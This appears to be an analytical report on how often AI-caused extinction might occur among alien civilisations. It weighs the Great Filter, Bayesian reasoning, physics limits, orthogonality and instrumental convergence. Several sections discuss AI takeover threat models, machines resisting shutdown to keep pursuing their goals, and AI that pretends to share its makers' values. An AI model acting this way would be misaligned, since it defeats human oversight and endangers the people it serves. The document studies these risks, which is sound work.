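# How common AI-caused extinction is among technological civilisations, and what evidence bears on it

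## What the question asks

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns humanity, and asks whether we would survive building machines far more capable than ourselves. The same question arises for other civilisations, if there are any. Suppose a thousand species across the universe each build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. The question is how many of those species it would drive extinct.

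In this report, *AI doom* means the extinction of the beings who made a civilisation, caused by AI they built. The doom frequency, f, is the share of superintelligence-building civilisations that end this way. If 950 out of a thousand such civilisations do, f is 95% and doom is the usual outcome. If 500 do, doom is as likely as not, and if 10 do, it is rare. Nobody on Earth has observed a case, so any view about f rests on indirect evidence.

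Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, introduces the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer who has detected an alien signal what one question she would ask the aliens. She says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that he wishes he had their answer.

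The film comes from a novel by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had made the same point himself in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He wrote that a single message from space would show that a civilisation can live through this period, since the senders evidently had. Superintelligence weakens that inference, because the sender might be a machine that outlived the species that built it. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) note in *The Great Filter* how often researchers have suggested that any aliens we find will be such machines. Even a message from living makers would show only that f is below 100%, and it could still be 99%.

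### Civilisations, humanity and branches of history

Someone who calls AI doom unlikely may be talking about civilisations, about humanity, or about the ways human history could go from here. People often confuse these. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if we act decisively and carefully, and he denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". (Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject.) He is making a claim about p, the probability that AI makes humanity extinct, not about how other civilisations fare.

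The two numbers can lie far apart in either direction:

- AI kills 10 species in a thousand, and humanity is behaving just as those 10 did. Then f is 1% and p might be 90%.
- AI kills 900 in a thousand, and humanity is taking the precautions that saved the other 100. Then f is 90% and p might be 5%.

Claims about the possible continuations of human history are easier to mistake for claims about p. Suppose nobody yet knows whether the training methods humans use can produce safe superintelligence. If they can, AI kills us in 1% of the ways history could continue from today, and if they can't, it kills us in 99%. Someone who gives the two possibilities even odds should set p at 50%, the average, even though the true share of continuations that end in doom is either 1% or 99%. So doom may be rare among our possible futures while p, given what anyone now knows, is 50%. Conversely, a person with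 misleading evidence could reasonably hold a low p in a world where almost every continuation ends in doom.

The share of continuations does not settle f either, because all the continuations start from the same primate on the same planet with the same AI companies, and aliens share none of that. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises the possibility that an AI in control of Earth might keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so, either aliens or humans in other branches of history (which some physicists take to be real). A reader's comment on the notes relies on the difference between the two. The reader gives the human branches only about a 1% chance of making the difference, because if AI kills us, the causes were probably strong enough to kill us in nearly every branch, leaving few survivors to bargain. The reader gives aliens a 5 to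 10% chance.

### Which civilisations count

A frequency needs a reference class, the set of cases over which it is measured. For f, the class is civilisations that reach the point of building superintelligence. Suppose that of a thousand species with advanced technology, 400 die early from war, disease or an asteroid, 400 live on but never build superintelligence because they can't or won't, and 200 build it and 100 of those are killed by it. Then f is 50%, but it would be 10% if the class were all thousand species.

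Here f is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The same 100 AI-caused extinctions amount to 10% of the thousand technological species and 20% of the 500 extinctions. Two people who agree on every event in this history could still seem to disagree if one puts the risk at 50% and the other at 10%. Comparisons between f and p can go wrong in the same way, because p allows for the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence. If f were 50%, humanity were a typical builder, and the chance that it builds superintelligence were 60%, p would be 30%.

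Wilman and colleagues discuss "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that roam a galaxy and destroy young civilisations. A species killed by such probes does not count towards f, because it did not build them. Every species ends eventually, so the definition of f also needs a limit on how long after an AI takeover an extinction still counts. Redwood Research count a human extinction only if AI takeover causes it and it comes within 300 years of the takeover, and a similar limit would work for other species.

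The word "rare" also needs a definition. The online forum post *ai x risk is a possible solution to the fermi paradox* considers the possibility that AI doom is "a highly-unusual thing to happen to civilisations". (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no one else in so old and large a universe.) One person might use that phrase for one case in ten and another for one in a million. Here, "rare" means an f below 5%, or fewer than 50 of the thousand species. This threshold is a convention, but it is low enough to make doom an exception and high enough that a modest sample of civilisations could in principle test it, unlike one in a million.

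Someone can think f may well be below 5% and still expect AI to kill a large share of the civilisations that build it, because that expectation also depends on how high f could otherwise be. A person who gives even odds to an f of 1% and an f of 90% is 50% confident that f is below 5%, but should still expect AI to kill 45.5% of those civilisations (half of 1% plus half of 90%).

### Extinction and takeover

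AI-caused extinction is narrower than AI takeover, because a species could permanently lose control of its world and still have living members. Redwood Research defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than by buying it from humans in deals they then largely honour. It defines extinction as the death of every human. People who agree to have their minds copied into computers do not count as dead.

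Their reason for thinking this could happen is that keeping people alive would take an AI little time and few resources. An AI pursuing industrial growth would destroy humans as a by-product if nothing restrained it, for instance by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. The notes put the chance of literal extinction, given a takeover, at about 25%, with about half of all people dying on average. Their author calls them low-effort and the topic very speculative. The commenter mentioned above found the framework reasonable but doubted that an AI would care even slightly.

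If the 25% held for other species, which nobody has grounds to assert, a takeover frequency of 40% would mean an f of 10%. Confusing takeover with extinction can therefore move an estimate across the 5% line, and some published estimates for humanity combine the two. For instance, the 2.6% in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* is one writer's probability that misaligned AI kills *or disempowers* everyone, whereas the book it disputes, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

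Misalignment is the usual cause of extinction in this literature, but the definition does not require it. Amodei also worries about obedient AI in the hands of terrorists or dictators. If such an AI followed an order that wiped out the civilisation that built it, the case would still count towards f.

### Weighing an observation

Indirect evidence helps us estimate f only if we would expect to see different things when f is high than when it is low. We measure this difference with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

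Even one known outcome could be strong evidence about f. Suppose we learned from a trustworthy report that one civilisation, drawn at random from all those that have built superintelligence, had survived. Its chance of surviving was 99% if f is 1%, and 10% if f is 90%. Survival is therefore 9.9 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so a person who had thought the two equally probable should now be about 91% confident that f is 1%.

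The astronomer's conversation with aliens in *Contact* would provide much less evidence about f, how often civilisations fail. Only survivors can reply, so learning that the aliens survived was nearly certain under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The existence of anyone to talk to is a separate observation, and might favour a lower f. The aliens could explain how they survived, but they could say how often others do only if they had kept count. On the simplest reckoning, humanity's survival so far is similarly weak evidence, because every species that builds superintelligence is alive just before it does so, including those that are about to die.

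### The Drake equation and the Great Filter

Astronomers were estimating how long civilisations last well before anyone applied the question to AI. The Drake equation, which Frank Drake wrote in 1961, estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we might be able to detect now. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors for planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the average number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

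AI-caused extinction could enter the Drake equation only through L, the average lifetime of a technological civilisation, which was poorly known from the start. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan (1963) used guesses for all the other factors and found that the number of civilisations is one tenth of L in years. The galaxy would then hold fewer than ten if they destroy themselves within a century, and more than ten million if they last more than a hundred million years. For L, he wrote, there was "not even one known terrestrial example". He chose ten million years, guessing that at least a few per cent of civilisations escape every danger and then live about as long as stars do.

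His hunch covered dangers of all kinds, with nuclear war foremost. It implies that the galaxy could hold many communicating civilisations even if most destroy themselves. If 90% of civilisations died within a century and the other 10% lasted a hundred million years, the average lifetime would still be about ten million years. Three decades later Sagan (1994), in *Pale blue dot*, wrote that some planetary civilisations pass safely through their time of perils and others perish, which is true for any f between the two extremes.

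In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that life able to cross space would sooner or later spread and visibly rearrange what it reached, but we see no sign of this in the sky. Any given piece of dead matter must therefore have an astronomically small chance of giving rise to life that spreads in this way. The Great Filter is whatever makes that chance so small. Hanson listed nine stages, from a suitable star system through the first reproducing molecules, simple and complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies and tool-using animals to our present state and finally a "colonization explosion". One or more of these steps must be much harder than it looks. Our future may be open if the hard step is behind us, but we should worry if it is still ahead. Contributors to the forum LessWrong name surviving the creation of human-level AI as one candidate for a hard step ahead.

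Wilman and colleagues show how a filter of the required size could arise without any single impossible step. Eleven independent steps with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of one in 10²², and the observable universe has roughly 10²² stars, so we would expect about one success. Only one of the eleven steps is that a civilisation does not destroy itself. They stress that the filter describes populations of planets and implies nothing definite about any individual species, so it bears on frequencies such as f but does not directly give p.

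All this evidence comes from our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light, or anything slower, could have reached us by now. We see a planet a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago. If its inhabitants built superintelligence half a billion years ago, no trace of what followed can have reached us yet. The thousand species of the opening example could all exist outside this region, dead or thriving, without changing what we see in the sky. Hanson therefore limits his claim to this region and allows that life may be spreading outside it.

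### No observed outcomes

The remaining evidence is indirect. Some people reason from theory about which goals AI acquires in training and which strategies would serve almost any goal. Others look at human history and ask how differently another species might have handled the same invention. Astronomers search for technosignatures, observable traces of technology such as radio signals or waste heat. Philosophers ask what follows from the fact that we exist, and exist this early. Engineers run experiments on present AI systems. Forecasters estimate the odds of AI-caused extinction, nearly always for humanity alone.

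No estimate of how common AI-caused extinction is can be checked against a known outcome. Wilman and colleagues say that with only one inhabited planet known, it is impossible to calculate how probable earlier steps were, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. We have at least one success to study for those steps, but none for superintelligence, because Earth has not yet been through it. Sagan made a more general point in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, that we have information on only one civilisation and cannot know the most important part, its future.

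The current tally of no survivals and no deaths is far from an adequate sample. If f were exactly 5%, 59 randomly chosen civilisations would all survive a little less than one time in twenty. Observing 59 survivals and no deaths would therefore be about enough, by the usual statistical standard, to conclude that doom is highly unusual in the sense used here.

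## Confidence about the speed of light and confidence about AI

Physicists are nearly certain that no alien spacecraft can travel faster than light, even though nobody has ever observed one. A commenter on *ai x risk is a possible solution to the fermi paradox* is rightly more confident that faster-than-light travel is impossible than that AI doom is highly unusual. The speed limit applies to any traveller with any engine, but the fate of a species that builds superintelligence may depend on who builds it, how they do it and how much time they have.

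### Why no alien outruns light

The limit follows from Lorentz symmetry, the property of physical law that makes experiments give the same results whichever way the laboratory faces and however fast it moves, provided it moves steadily. The speed of light in empty space, c, is then the same for everyone. *KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity* (2025) describes c as an upper bound on the speed of anything with mass.

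The energy needed for travel illustrates the limit. An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This is 0.15mc² at half the speed of light, 6.1mc² at 99% and about 70mc² at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as v approaches c. It depends only on mass and speed, so it is the same for any engine, fuel or species.

Physicists have tested the symmetry in many ways. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in two perpendicular directions and found no difference. *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10⁻¹⁸* (Nagel, Parker and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison using microwaves circulating inside two sapphire cylinders, set at right angles and cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero. If light travelled faster in one direction, the difference between the cylinders' resonant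 frequencies would vary as the apparatus turned. It turned once every 100 seconds over a year, while the Earth's motion carried it through further orientations.

The relative shift was (9.2 ± 10.7) × 10⁻¹⁹, which is consistent with zero. A larger signal appeared at twice the turntable's rotation rate, but the team attributed it mainly to magnetic fields. They relied on variations that follow the Earth's rotation and orbit, where this disturbance was negligible. Their analysis assumes that the electrons in the sapphire obey Lorentz symmetry.

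Another test compared the speeds of light and gravity. On 17 August 2017 detectors on Earth picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars. A burst of gamma rays, a form of light, arrived from the same part of the sky 1.74 seconds later. Both had been travelling for more than a hundred million years. *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) puts the probability that the two signals coincided by chance at one in 20 million.

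To compare the two speeds, the teams had to assume when the gamma rays set out. If they left at the peak of the gravitational waves, gravity was faster than light by at most 7 parts in 10¹⁶. If they left ten seconds after the peak, they gained about eight seconds on the gravitational waves along the way, and gravity was slower by at most 3 parts in 10¹⁵. Some unusual models of the merger allow longer gaps, which would loosen both bounds about a hundredfold. According to *Neutron stars as extreme gravity probes* (2024), the event still gave the strongest constraint on the speed of gravity seven years later.

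Neutrinos, which have very little mass and rarely interact with anything, provide a third test. In 2023 a detector on the floor of the Mediterranean recorded one with roughly 30,000 times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. A neutrino moving faster than light should quickly lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons. Because this one still had so much energy when it arrived, probably from outside our galaxy, it can have exceeded c by only a minute amount, if at all. A reanalysis in *Superluminal constraints from ultra-high-energy neutrino events* (2025) tightened the limit by about 20% for sources in the nearby universe.

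Spectra of distant objects provide evidence that any aliens there live under the same laws of physics as we do. Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations*, studied light from two quasars, the very bright centres of remote galaxies. The light passed through other galaxies on its way to us, where water and a simple carbon compound absorbed particular frequencies. Those frequencies depend on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and has the speed of light, c, in its definition. The dependence differs between the two substances, so if the constant had been different in those galaxies, their absorption lines would be shifted relative to each other. In the better of the two cases, the lines agreed so closely that the constant can have differed from its present value by no more than 0.55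 parts per million when the universe was about half its present age.

Some earlier studies reported a variation, including one of about 8 parts per million along an axis across the sky. Muller and colleagues think errors in the optical measurements probably explain such reports. Both of their quasars lie within about 40 degrees of that axis, so their result is a fair test of the claim. The result is good evidence that electromagnetism works there as it does here, though it does not measure c by itself.

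Physicists still think relativity may need correcting. As Nagel and colleagues explain, many proposals for uniting gravity with quantum theory let Lorentz symmetry fail slightly. But a failure small enough to have escaped these tests would not help a traveller. A ship that beat light by 7 parts in 10¹⁶ would gain about two seconds over a hundred million light years. General relativity also has solutions, such as wormholes, that would shorten the route, though they seem to need exotic matter that nobody knows how to obtain. So we have strong reasons, though not proof, to think that every alien is slower than light, and those reasons apply to all aliens at once.

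### How fast a probe can travel

Claims about how close a spacecraft can get to the speed of light are less secure, because they mix physics with engineering. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate achievable speeds by what they call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform.

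Their probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine. A fixed launcher supplies the initial speed, so the probe needs fuel only to stop. The relativistic rocket equation, Δv = c tanh[(I/c) ln(m₀/m₁)], determines how much fuel it needs. Here Δv is the change in speed, m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking, and I measures how much push the rocket gets from each kilogram of fuel.

Because a rocket's change in speed depends on the logarithm of its mass ratio, small gains in speed can require enormous amounts of fuel. A probe with a fission rocket would weigh about 31 tonnes if it had to stop from half the speed of light (c), and more than Jupiter if it had to stop from 99% of c. Fusion could stop a 14-tonne probe from 80% of c, and antimatter could stop one of about 3 kilograms from 99%. Dust is also a danger. At 99% of c, a speck of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy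 of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy to be reasonably sure that one arrives. At 50% or 80% of c, they would send two.

An alien engineer would face the same rocket equation and get the same energy from splitting a uranium atom. Other inputs to the calculation are guesses about what engineers can achieve. Armstrong and Sandberg assume, "somewhat arbitrarily", that a fission rocket could reach 90% of its theoretical efficiency. If it reached only 50%, the rocket equation would put the mass of the slowest probe at about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31. Their preferred mass for the copying machine is 30 grams, but their upper bound is 500 tonnes. We can therefore be fairly confident that an advanced species could send probes at half the speed of light, though less confident than we are that it could not exceed c. We should be less confident still that a given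 species would choose to send them.

### What "hard to align" refers to

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue goals its makers would accept. A claim that this is hard is incomplete unless it specifies who is trying, with what methods and by when. The best-known pessimists do specify this. In *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky calls alignment difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have". *The Problem*, MIRI's position statement, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

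Both claims are about one species and its present methods. Someone could accept both and still think that a species would survive if it studied the problem for two more centuries before building superintelligence. Either claim implies a high f only if we also assume that most species build superintelligence while understanding it about as poorly as we do.

Part of the difficulty of making AI safe could apply to every civilisation, as mathematics does. For example, testing a system in some situations may never show how it will behave in new ones. The rest of the difficulty depends on biology, institutions and luck. A long-lived species with a single government might delay building powerful AI for centuries, while rival companies might not delay it for even a year. A species might also happen to discover a kind of AI that is easy to inspect before it discovers a more powerful kind that is not.

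The commenter who made the comparison with light speed also makes this distinction. They expect AI doom to be quite unusual if faster-than-light travel is possible, but they exclude institutional failures because these do not affect the "absolute difficulty of the technical problem". They think making an AI follow instructions is fairly easy and is enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, even if the AI does not share its makers' values.

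That argument covers only the general part of the difficulty, but f depends on both parts. Suppose an easy method always works, but 30% of the civilisations that build superintelligence rush ahead without it and die. Then f is 30%. Or suppose the problem is extremely hard, but nearly every civilisation notices this and refuses to build superintelligence until it has a solution. Then f could be close to zero.

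Yudkowsky also thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in building a powerful AI that is not almost certain to kill everyone, and that a project which got that far could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. If he is right, the risk to any one species is usually either very high or very low, but f still depends on what share of species are at high risk. It would be about 90% if 90% of them were, and about 10% if 10% were.

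### The same p with a different f

The difference between shared difficulty and local luck matters even to people who agree on humanity's chances. Suppose humanity is certain to build superintelligence, and we have no reason to think ourselves safer or more reckless than other builders. Then p is the probability-weighted average of the possible values of f. Let p be 50%.

If the problem is equally hard for everyone and how a civilisation builds AI makes little difference, nearly all civilisations meet the same fate, so f is near 0 or near 1, and we do not know which. If each civilisation's fate is instead like a separate toss of a fair coin, f is close to one half.

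Most people's views will lie between these two, and a Beta distribution is a standard way to describe them. It spreads belief over values of f from 0 to 1, and two numbers, a and b, control its shape. The probability density at f is proportional to f^(a−1) × (1 − f)^(b−1), and the average is a/(a + b). If we learn the fates of n builders chosen at random, of whom k went extinct, the average becomes (a + k)/(a + b + n).

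Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(50, 50) both give a p of 50%. The first puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%, so it suits someone who thinks the danger is largely the same for every civilisation. The second puts about 95% of its weight between 40% and 60%, so it suits someone who thinks outcomes depend mostly on local luck. The table compares them with the two extreme cases.

| View of f | Chance that f is below 5% | p after learning of one alien extinction | p after learning of one alien survival |
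|---|---|---|---|
| All civilisations share one fate | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | about 14% | 75% | 25% |
| Beta(50, 50) | practically nil | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Each fate is a separate fair coin toss | 0% | 50% | 50% |

People who hold the two Beta views would agree about humanity's risk but disagree about whether AI doom is rare in the universe. The first would say it may well be, and the second would say it certainly is not. News of a single alien extinction would raise the first person's p from 50% to 75%, whereas the second would have to hear of a hundred in a row to move as far. That single extinction would also cut the probability the first person gives to f being below 5% from 14% to about 0.5%, while a single survival would instead raise it from 14% to about 28%.

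Someone who does not know whether the danger is shared or local can give the two views equal weight. Then p is still 50%, and the chance that f is below 5% is about 7%. News of one alien extinction would raise p to about 63%, but it would not help this person decide between the views, because both gave that extinction an even chance. A second extinction would slightly favour shared danger. Two extinctions in two cases have a probability of 37.5% if the danger is shared and about 25% if it is local, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

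### The chance that an argument is flawed

We have no such news, so confidence about f has to come from arguments, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a probability, they really give the probability of the event if their argument is sound. Write X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is

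P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then slightly more than one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

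The chance of error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in a theory, errors in the model that applies it to a particular case, and errors in calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody knew when he made it that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For AI, errors in theory and model are a greater worry than errors in calculation, because there is no accepted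 theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

Ord and colleagues mainly discuss how doubt about an argument should raise a very low probability, but they note that it should also lower a very high one. To illustrate with invented figures, consider two opposing arguments about a randomly chosen civilisation that builds superintelligence. If the first is sound, the probability that AI destroys that civilisation is 99.9%, and if the second is sound, it is 0.1%. Suppose each argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the probability of extinction is 30% if it is not. Someone who relies on the first argument should then end up at about 86%, and someone who relies on the second at about 6%. The first person could reach 99% only by cutting the chance of a flaw to about 1.3%, which would be hard to justify for an argument about machines nobody has built.

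A pessimist can correctly reply that if one argument for doom fails, AI may still be deadly for some other reason. The formula allows for this. If the pessimist thinks extinction would be 90% likely even with the argument flawed, the total is 98%. But the pessimist then has to support the 90% with a separate argument. An optimist who claims that extinction would be very unlikely even if the argument for safety failed has to do the same.

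Claims about the speed of light can also be wrong. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. A note added to *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that the team found a faulty connection in an optical fibre that carried the time signal, and that a comparison with a neighbouring detector showed the two had been out of step by about 73 billionths of a second since 2008. Another experiment, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos and found their speed consistent with that of light. OPERA's own repeat measurement, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), put any difference from light speed below about two parts in a million.

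Here the flaw was in the evidence against the limit, and other teams could check that evidence within months. The case for the limit also does not depend on any one experiment. A fault in the sapphire crystals would not have made gravitational waves and gamma rays arrive almost together. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments because they can all fail only if each has its own flaw.

### AI claims that may hold for every species

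Some claims about AI may deserve nearly as much confidence as the light-speed limit, because they rest on facts that hold for any civilisation that builds AI. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever do some specified thing. Nor can anyone observe how an AI behaves once it is able to overpower its makers until it is able to do so. A defender of high confidence can say that pessimism about AI rests on facts like these, which biology and politics cannot change.

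The facts are secure, but getting from them to a value of f takes more steps. The theorem rules out a method that checks every program, but programmers do prove that particular programs behave as intended, usually by writing them so that a proof is possible. Perhaps nobody can build superintelligence that way, but the theorem does not show this. Similarly, an AI that behaved well while weak might continue to behave well once strong. The energy formula likewise sets a limit on every spacecraft, but Armstrong and Sandberg still needed assumptions about fuel, dust and payload to arrive at a speed.

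Each extra step in an argument lowers confidence in its conclusion. An argument for a very high f might rest on four claims: superintelligence pursues goals of its own, these goals are usually the wrong ones, its makers fail to notice in time, and an AI with the wrong goals kills them. A person who is 95% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be about 81% sure of all four.

An argument for a very low f has the same weakness. Learning in general may work in such a way that a machine trained to follow instructions keeps following them as it becomes more capable. But so far people have seen this only in the kinds of AI that humans build, none of which was a superintelligence. An obedient AI could also carry out a catastrophic order.

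Several independent arguments would justify more confidence than one. If two arguments each had a 20% chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be only 4%. But arguments about alien AI tend to share assumptions, such as that other species train their machines roughly as we do. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all the arguments depending on it fail is at least 10%, however many there are.

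## Arguments that every civilisation would face the same danger

Yudkowsky has made the best-known case that superintelligence would kill its makers, first in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and then, with Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". But Yudkowsky and Soares write elsewhere that an AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". If that is right, AIs built by other species should also be very unlikely to share their makers' preferences.

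A premise of this case may hold for anyone who makes a mind, only for those who make one by trial and error, or only for the companies building AI on Earth today. Only premises that apply beyond Earth can support a high f.

### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports it with a thought experiment. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A machine that made paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, so it could be just as clever at solving it.

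The weak form of the thesis is only that such a machine is possible. The strong form is that the machine also needs no extra complication or mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless. The thesis excludes goals that nobody could work out how to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

*Orthogonality*, a supplement on the book's website, applies the idea to aliens. It describes imaginary birds that evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One of them guesses that quite a few evolved species have love and friendship, which seem to her less accidental than a sense of humour. She is less hopeful about the machines those species might build, because building a machine is so unlike evolution.

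The orthogonality thesis holds for any civilisation that builds minds, but it is only a claim about which minds are possible. Arbital points out that it also implies that a kind superintelligence is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for inferring that hostile AI is likely from the fact that it is possible. Most possible minds may well be indifferent to their makers, but makers don't pick minds at random. As the book's website acknowledges, any method of growing AIs makes some preferences easier to instil than others.

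Orthogonality by itself is compatible with any f from 0% to 100%. But it does mean that no civilisation can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that killing its makers is wrong.

### Most goals make power useful

A machine that pursues a long-term goal usually does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources. Stephen Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence. Such a machine could try to avoid being switched off without fearing death. *The Problem* compares a person who tries to switch it off to a wall in its path, because both are obstacles to its goal.

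Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and receives a reward R(s) in each state s. They defined the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well a perfect player could do from there:

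Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it values later rewards, and E is the average over reward functions. The theorem applies when one option leads to all the outcomes the other does, or to equivalent ones, and also to more. For any set of rewards, at least as many of the ways to shuffle them among the states favour the option that leads to more outcomes as favour the other.

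Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards for all four states come independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one in four chance of having the highest reward, so staying on is better for three quarters of reward functions. With 999 other final states instead of three, staying on is better for 99.9%.

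The theorem does not depend on who built the agent, so it applies to alien machines as much as to ours. But its assumptions are demanding. The agent must act optimally, although Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed this condition in 2022. The result about final states also requires the agent to value distant rewards almost as much as near ones. And the theorem counts reward functions regardless of which ones training would produce. "Power" here means having options, which an agent could keep open without harming anyone.

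Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the project AI Impacts, doubts that useful machines would behave like the agents in such proofs. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she notes that pursuing a goal perfectly would take more computation than any physical system could do. Real agents therefore fall short of this to varying degrees, with thermostats at the low end. A household robot might run on a vast number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

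Grace adds that a chess player who cares only about the current timed game has no reason to spend the game accumulating resources. Even for longer-term goals, taking over the world is so difficult that it is worth trying for hardly any human goal. It would be easier for an AI, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be worth trying.

*The Problem* argues that, in a world full of surprises, a machine can finish a long project only if it keeps finding ways around whatever blocks it, which the paper calls goal-directed behaviour. A species that wants machines to run long projects will therefore tend to build goal-directed ones. This seems right, but a machine's goals might not extend beyond its project.

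The limits on computation apply to every civilisation, but they do not imply a low f. Humans also fall far short of being utility maximisers, agents that always do whatever best serves their goals, yet Grace thinks they "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". She also argues that buyers may prefer machines with limited goals, because overzealous ones cause trouble. This preference would protect only species whose builders notice the trouble and can avoid it.

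### Training selects behaviour

Engineers train a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well on the training cases, rather than by writing a goal into it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour on those cases but different behaviour on new ones. *IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment in which an AI learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still went to the end of the level.

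Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food and a desire for sex, and their descendants invented junk food and contraception. He expects the same of machines because training corrects false beliefs about the world, which make a machine's predictions fail, but not a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training. He concludes that a machine's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good conduct will.

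This premise applies to any maker who selects minds by how they behave, whether with computers or by breeding animals, but not to one who understands minds well enough to design them. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not claiming anything is impossible in principle. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

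Trial and error may be the usual route to powerful AI across the universe, because it requires little understanding. Evolution produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding at all. A species could also learn to train minds long before it learned how they work, as humans have. This is little more than a guess, though, because we have only our own history to go on.

Grace questions whether the learned goals would differ enough from human values to matter. People differ in their values too, so a machine with slightly wrong values might be no worse than a human stranger in charge. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose.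 Machines that learn from many examples tend to make small errors everywhere, and small errors in values might be tolerable.

She makes an exception for a machine that understands its situation and only pretends to share its makers' goals, since its real goals could be almost anything. A reader of her post objects that it is much harder to check whether a machine has understood someone's values than whether a picture of a face is wrong, which anyone can see.

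If Grace is right about learning in general, most species that train AI on plenty of good examples should be safe from this failure. Her objection therefore supports a low f as well as a low p.

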